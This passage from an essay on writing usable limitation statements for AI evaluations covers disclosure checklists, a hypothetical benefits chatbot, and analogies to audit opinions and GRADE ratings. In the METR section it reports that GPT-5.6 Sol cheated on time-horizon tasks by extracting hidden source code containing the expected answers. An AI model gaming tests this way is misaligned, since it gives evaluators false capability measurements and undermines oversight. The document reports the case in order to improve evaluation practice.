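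A completed box can also contain no useful information. The agency could write "contamination: considered" without comparing the public questions with its own new ones. A checklist that counts completed boxes would treat this entry the same as a report of 95.0% accuracy on public questions and 83.3% on new ones. Reuel and colleagues used a 0-to-3 scale that would distinguish the two, but someone would have to read each answer. They warn that exposing gaps may encourage superficial compliance, and that extra reporting could burden smaller developers most.

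A temperature of 0.7 means little to a non-specialist such as the manager of a benefits website, so *Evaluation Cards* has a summary view that reports missing settings with the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Policy staff in the interviews liked having the information in one place, and one said it saved a great deal of time. But the researchers haven't yet run systematic usability tests, so there is little evidence that the summaries lead to better decisions. Even with a clear warning about a missing prompt, the manager can't tell whether to delay the launch, which depends on how the limitation is worded.

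### Whether checklists change what people report

The evidence that checklists improve reporting is weak. Medicine has several established guidelines for reporting AI studies, and 28% of the full-text medical papers audited in *Frontier Lag* gave a test date, compared with 5% in coding. But full disclosure of settings was less common in medicine (1.3%) than in coding (2.4%). The fields also differ in many other ways, and *Frontier Lag* notes that the existing medical guidelines don't cover the most common type of study in its audit, a test of an existing model on a practical task.

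The share of papers reporting every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026, while the share reporting a test date showed no clear trend. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which publicly rates developers on their disclosures, fell from 58 to 40 over its last two releases, so publicity alone evidently hasn't been enough to keep those disclosures from declining.

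Developers' accounts suggest that requirements would have more effect than recommendations, so enforcement by journals, regulators and buyers seems more promising than another voluntary form. However, enforcing a checklist gives people a stronger reason to fill in boxes without thinking.

Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028, but acknowledge that any improvement by then wouldn't show that the checklist caused it. A journal could test the checklist's effect sooner by requiring the three core items from a random half of submitting authors. Reviewers who didn't know which group each paper was in could then score the papers for detail, and readers could try to identify which systems and uses the results covered.

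## Writing a limitation that a reader can use

A report can cover every item on a checklist and still end by warning that "results may not generalise". That warning applies to every assessment, so it doesn't help a reader tell a strong result from a weak one or decide what to do. The manager of the benefits website could take it as a reason to leave out Spanish or delay the launch, or could ignore it and go ahead.

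Medical papers have the same problem. *Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies* (Puhan, Akl and colleagues, 2012) describes a review of 300 papers. Of these, 73% acknowledged limitations, but few discussed how these could have affected the interpretation of the findings.

### Why researchers write vague limitations

For *REAL ML*, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) worked with 30 researchers in machine learning and related fields to find out what makes limitations hard to write. More than half raised the fear that admitting limitations would get a paper rejected. One said that reviewers may reject a paper for listing too few limitations or too many, and another usually stopped at three or four. Some participants also played down their limitations, because reviewers value general results and a limitation often shows where a result stops being general. Page limits forced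 researchers to choose which limitations to include, but there was no agreed way to rank them, and one participant's colleagues kept asking for a "Richter scale" of severity.

AI developers have plenty of room in their system cards, but they are also selling the product they describe.

Smith and colleagues turned their findings into a worksheet. For each limitation, authors spend about ten minutes writing down where it came from, what they could have done instead, and what different readers need to know about it. The four researchers who tried a near-final version all said they felt better prepared to write about limitations, but Smith and colleagues haven't tested whether the worksheet improves what people publish.

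### The parts of a usable statement

Ross and Bibler Zaidi (2019), in *Limited by our limitations*, say authors should describe a limitation, explain its implications, discuss alternative approaches and report what they did to reduce it. Puhan and colleagues add the direction and size of the possible error. Someone deciding whether to use an AI system needs a slightly different list:

- what the assessors tested, including the version, date and access route
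- which conclusion the limitation affects
- whether the result is more likely to be too high or too low
- how large the error could be, or why nobody knows
- what event or test would change the conclusion

Assessors often know the direction of an error even when they can't estimate its size. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a disclaimer that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". A customer who always uses one effort setting should therefore expect the same or lower scores on average.

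The last item on the list gives a result an end date. *Version Drift*, an essay on outdated evaluations, recommends that a published result also carry a status, such as current for a named snapshot, provisionally applicable to the next version until someone retests it, or expired.

### Measured, bounded and unexamined limits

Assessors know much more about some limitations than others, and the wording should make the difference clear.

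Evaluators who have measured a limit can give a figure for it. For example, the agency measured an 11.7-point gap between scores on the public questions and scores on its own new ones, although it doesn't know the cause.

Evaluators who have bounded a limitation can state the largest error it could cause. OpenAI did this in some of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, which refuses certain questions that could help with either research or harm. Refusals make a model look less capable than it is, so OpenAI counted them as successes to get an upper bound. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary that quotes OpenAI on this adjustment, suggests that it caused the few large jumps in those scores. A reader who mistakes an upper bound for a measurement may infer progress that didn't happen.

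If assessors haven't examined a limit, they should say so and explain why. For example, the agency asked no questions in Spanish. If it added "but we expect any difference to be small", readers could mistake a guess for a bound.

A guess can also be too alarming. One participant in the *REAL ML* study objected to speculative warnings, citing advice to pregnant women that went unchecked for decades. If the agency warned that the chatbot "may be dangerous in Spanish", it could deter claimants from using a service that works. Smith and colleagues advise authors to start with what they know and label any speculation as speculation. The agency can still use an unexamined limit to decide what to test next.

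### A weak limitation and a good one

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the new model with earlier ones on difficult safety prompts and notes that "evals are subject to some variation". A reader can't tell from this whether a two-point improvement is real. The card is more useful where it gives 95% confidence intervals for one set of jailbreak tests, and where it warns that tests of how the model treats users under 18 focus on difficult cases, so the results don't estimate how often problems occur in normal use.

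METR (2026) gives a much more useful limitation in its evaluation of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

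| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

METR wrote that it did "not consider any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement". It still believed that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. A reader therefore knows not to rely on the numbers and what evidence supports the remaining conclusion. METR could have improved the statement by naming a test that would establish the figure, such as a set of long tasks without the flaws that the model exploited.

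### Model sentences for the five kinds of failure

The wording in this table is invented, but the figures are real.

| Kind of failure | Source of the figures | Model wording |
|---|---|---|
| Version drift | Chen and colleagues | GPT-4's March 2023 snapshot scored 86.6% on medical exam questions and its June snapshot scored 4.2 points lower, so repeat the test before moving to a new snapshot. |
| Hidden access layers | Kirgis and colleagues | GPT-4o showed about 1.7 times as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat window, so our API figures probably overstate the harm to chat users. We don't know why, but OpenAI's routing records might show it. |
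| Context transfer | Bean and colleagues | The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone, but people using them did so in under 34.5%, so the first figure is at least 60 points too high as a guide to public use. A trial with newer models could change this. |
| Contamination | Zhang, Da and colleagues | Some models scored up to 8 points lower on new problems of similar difficulty, so don't rely on a lead of less than 8 points until both models have tried the new problems. |
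| Rare failures | A study cited by Reichherzer and colleagues | We saw no misgrading in 2,800 runs, but if the runs were independent the true rate could still be as high as 0.11%. About 30,000 clean runs would lower that limit to 0.01%. |

### The agency's statement

A vague statement of the agency's limitations might read:

> The chatbot performed well, with 88% accuracy and no dangerous answers. Results may not generalise to other languages or future versions, and rare errors cannot be ruled out.

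A more useful version takes longer to read:

> In March 2026 we put 300 English questions (50 base questions in six wordings each) to the chatbot through the provider's API, using an alias. The chatbot got 95.0% of the public questions right but only 83.3% of the ones we wrote. It may have trained on the public questions, or they may be easier, so the overall figure of 88% is probably too high for new questions. We therefore use 83.3%, with a range of roughly 74% to 93%, which is too wide to tell whether the chatbot meets a minimum of 85%. Eighty more base questions would narrow the range to about 5 points either way. The provider can replace the model behind the alias, and accuracy could then rise or fall. This result expires when that happens, or when anyone changes the instructions, filters or tools. Repeating the same 300 questions would reliably detect only a fall of about 9 points or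 more. We haven't tested the live website, where different instructions and filters could make answers better or worse. To find out, we need to put the same questions to the website and the API on the same days. We asked no questions in Spanish, so we have no estimate of accuracy or safety for Spanish speakers. We suspect that accuracy is lower, but this is a guess. To check, we need questions from Spanish-speaking claimants, with answers marked by bilingual advisers. We found no dangerous answers in our test. Different wordings of a question tend to fail together, so we count only the 50 base questions, which means the true rate could be as high as 5.8%, or 58,000 in a million conversations. It may be far lower. This limit assumes that we recognised every dangerous answer and that real questions resemble ours. If advisers read 1,000 live conversations and found no dangerous answers, the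 limit would fall to about 0.3%.

The range in the first point allows for the wordings by tripling the variance, as the earlier comparison of public and new questions did.

With the vague version, the manager would probably launch in both languages. The longer version supports a small English-only trial, with Spanish speakers going to a human adviser until the agency has tested Spanish. It also makes someone responsible for watching for the provider's notices and retesting whenever the version changes, before the new model answers claimants if the notice period allows.

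The fifth point means that advisers have to monitor the trial for dangerous answers, and it helps set the trial's size. If the agency will accept a risk of about ten dangerous answers while it learns more, it should start with about 170 conversations (10 divided by 5.8%), not the 1,000 that a 1% limit would allow. Advisers should read the conversations soon enough to correct bad advice before a claimant loses money.

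The first point is the hardest to act on. An accuracy of 80% might be acceptable for a trial in which advisers check every answer, but if the agency requires 85% for an unsupervised website, it shouldn't open one on this evidence.

### When two limits combine

The agency plans to retest after every update to address version drift, but it also admits that its test is small. Together, these limitations mean that a retest may miss a change caused by an update.

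Suppose an update lowers accuracy by 4 points. If 10% of the results change between right and wrong, and the 300 answers provide only as much information as 100 independent ones, the retest has about a 25% chance of producing a statistically significant result. Even if the two scores were identical, the 95% interval would include a fall of about 6 points. The agency should therefore report "we found no change, but accuracy could have fallen by up to 6 points", not "the update did not affect accuracy".

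Established tests have this problem too. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* points out that the intervals on METR's time horizons for GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 overlap substantially, although Sonnet 3.5 came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose four updates each lowered the score by 2 points. If the agency compared each version only with the one before, it would have about a 10% chance of detecting each fall, and could easily miss the total fall of 8 points. It should also compare every new version with the March result, because that comparison would more likely than not reveal an 8-point fall.

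If the September retest also found no dangerous answers in 300, the limit for the new model would still be 5.8%. It would be a similar mistake for the agency to add the two rounds together and claim 600 clean answers, because the rounds would cover two different models and the same 50 base questions.

### How auditors and medical reviewers state limits

Financial auditors have strict rules for what to write when they can't get enough evidence. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), the Irish version of an international standard, covers cases such as a company that won't let its auditor watch the stock count. The auditor first asks management to lift the restriction and looks for another way to get the evidence. If that fails, the wording depends on how much damage an undetected error could do:

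- If the error could be material (large enough to matter to readers) but not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion. The accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of the problem, which the report describes.
- If the error could be both material and pervasive, the auditor gives a disclaimer of opinion, which means stating no view on the accounts as a whole. An error is pervasive if, for example, it could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts.

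The wording also shows how much the auditor knows. Auditors write "possible effects" when evidence is missing and "effects" when they have found an error, in which case they must also give its size or say that this isn't practicable. Under the standard, "subject to" is too weak for a qualified opinion, so auditors can't use it.

If one in twenty of the agency's conversations were in Spanish, the agency could describe the service as sound except for the possible effects of untested Spanish answers, provided that its evidence on English was good enough. If half were in Spanish, it should give no overall opinion. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole generally can't give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report. The agency shouldn't copy that rule, because its English result is useful by itself.

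Under the standard, an auditor may in extremely rare cases have to disclaim an opinion because of how several uncertainties might interact, even with enough evidence about each one.

Medical reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists five reasons to lower a rating: risk of bias, imprecision, inconsistency, publication bias and indirectness. Evidence is indirect when the people, treatment or outcome studied differ from those the reviewers care about. *High-flow nasal oxygenation during gastrointestinal endoscopy*, a review that uses GRADE, lowers the rating by one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one.

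The certainty rating then determines the wording. In *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, a treatment "reduces" a risk if certainty is high, "probably reduces" it if certainty is moderate, and "may reduce" it if certainty is low. The effects are "very uncertain" if certainty is very low.

Suppose the agency used its March result to predict how well a newer model would answer in Spanish. The users and the model would both differ from those it tested, and the result is also imprecise. If each of these three problems lowered the rating by one level, it would fall from high to very low, and the agency could say only that accuracy in Spanish is very uncertain. The rating is a useful check on overconfident wording, but it doesn't show whether the March figure is too high or too low. Nobody has established how many levels to subtract for a change of language.

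When Anthropic assessed Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It explained that recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain, so readers can at least see why the rating changed.

### Selective quotation and where the statement belongs

Critics can quote a precise limitation out of context. A newspaper might report that the agency's chatbot "could give 58,000 dangerous answers a month", leaving out that the test found none and that the true rate may be far lower. An agency that expects such a headline may prefer to state the limitation vaguely.

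The agency can make this harder by putting the finding and its limit in one sentence: "We found no dangerous answers to 50 questions, a test too small to rule out a rate of up to 5.8%." One article about METR's results offers mild support for this approach. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) led with the range from 11.3 to more than 270 hours and explained that it came from how cheating was treated. METR had made the range part of the result, so there was no single number to quote.

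A vague limitation doesn't prevent selective quotation, because people can quote the 88% and leave out the warning. Many readers never get past the abstract, and Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 2.2% of abstracts on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on, about a tenth of the share of full papers that did.

The other objection is that detailed limitations bury the finding, and a list of twenty would do that. The agency should rank its limitations by how likely they are to change a decision, put the top few beside the result, and put settings such as temperature in an appendix.

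But moving a limitation to the front may not be enough to change readers' confidence in the results. In *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read a medical abstract with or without a short limitations section. Average confidence in the results was 4.4 out of 10 with the section and 4.6 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial was probably large enough to detect a difference of one point.

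The added limitations sections had a median of 27 words and named problems such as small samples. The one in the published example didn't state how far the problems could have changed the result, and the conclusion after it was unchanged. The trial therefore doesn't show how readers would respond to a limitation that gives the direction and size of its effect on the result, or to a conclusion that takes the limitation into account. Puhan and colleagues recommend a sentence on the main limitations in the abstract and a conclusion that reflects how serious they are. Auditors go further and put the exception in the opinion itself.

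The agency's report could therefore open with "The chatbot is ready for a small, supervised trial in English. We have not tested it in Spanish, and this conclusion no longer applies if the model changes." The five numbered points should come next, before any charts or scores.

Anything that affects trust in the whole assessment belongs at the top too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives the assessment dates and a statement about redactions before its summary. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a note that OpenAI had to approve the text. METR adds in a footnote that the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

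The statement also needs updating wherever people still use the result. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 22 September it corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark, because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly. The card's change log records the correction, but anyone who had copied the old scores into a slide would have missed it. If the agency's 88% appears in a board paper or on a supplier's website, the copy should include the test date and a link to the current statement.
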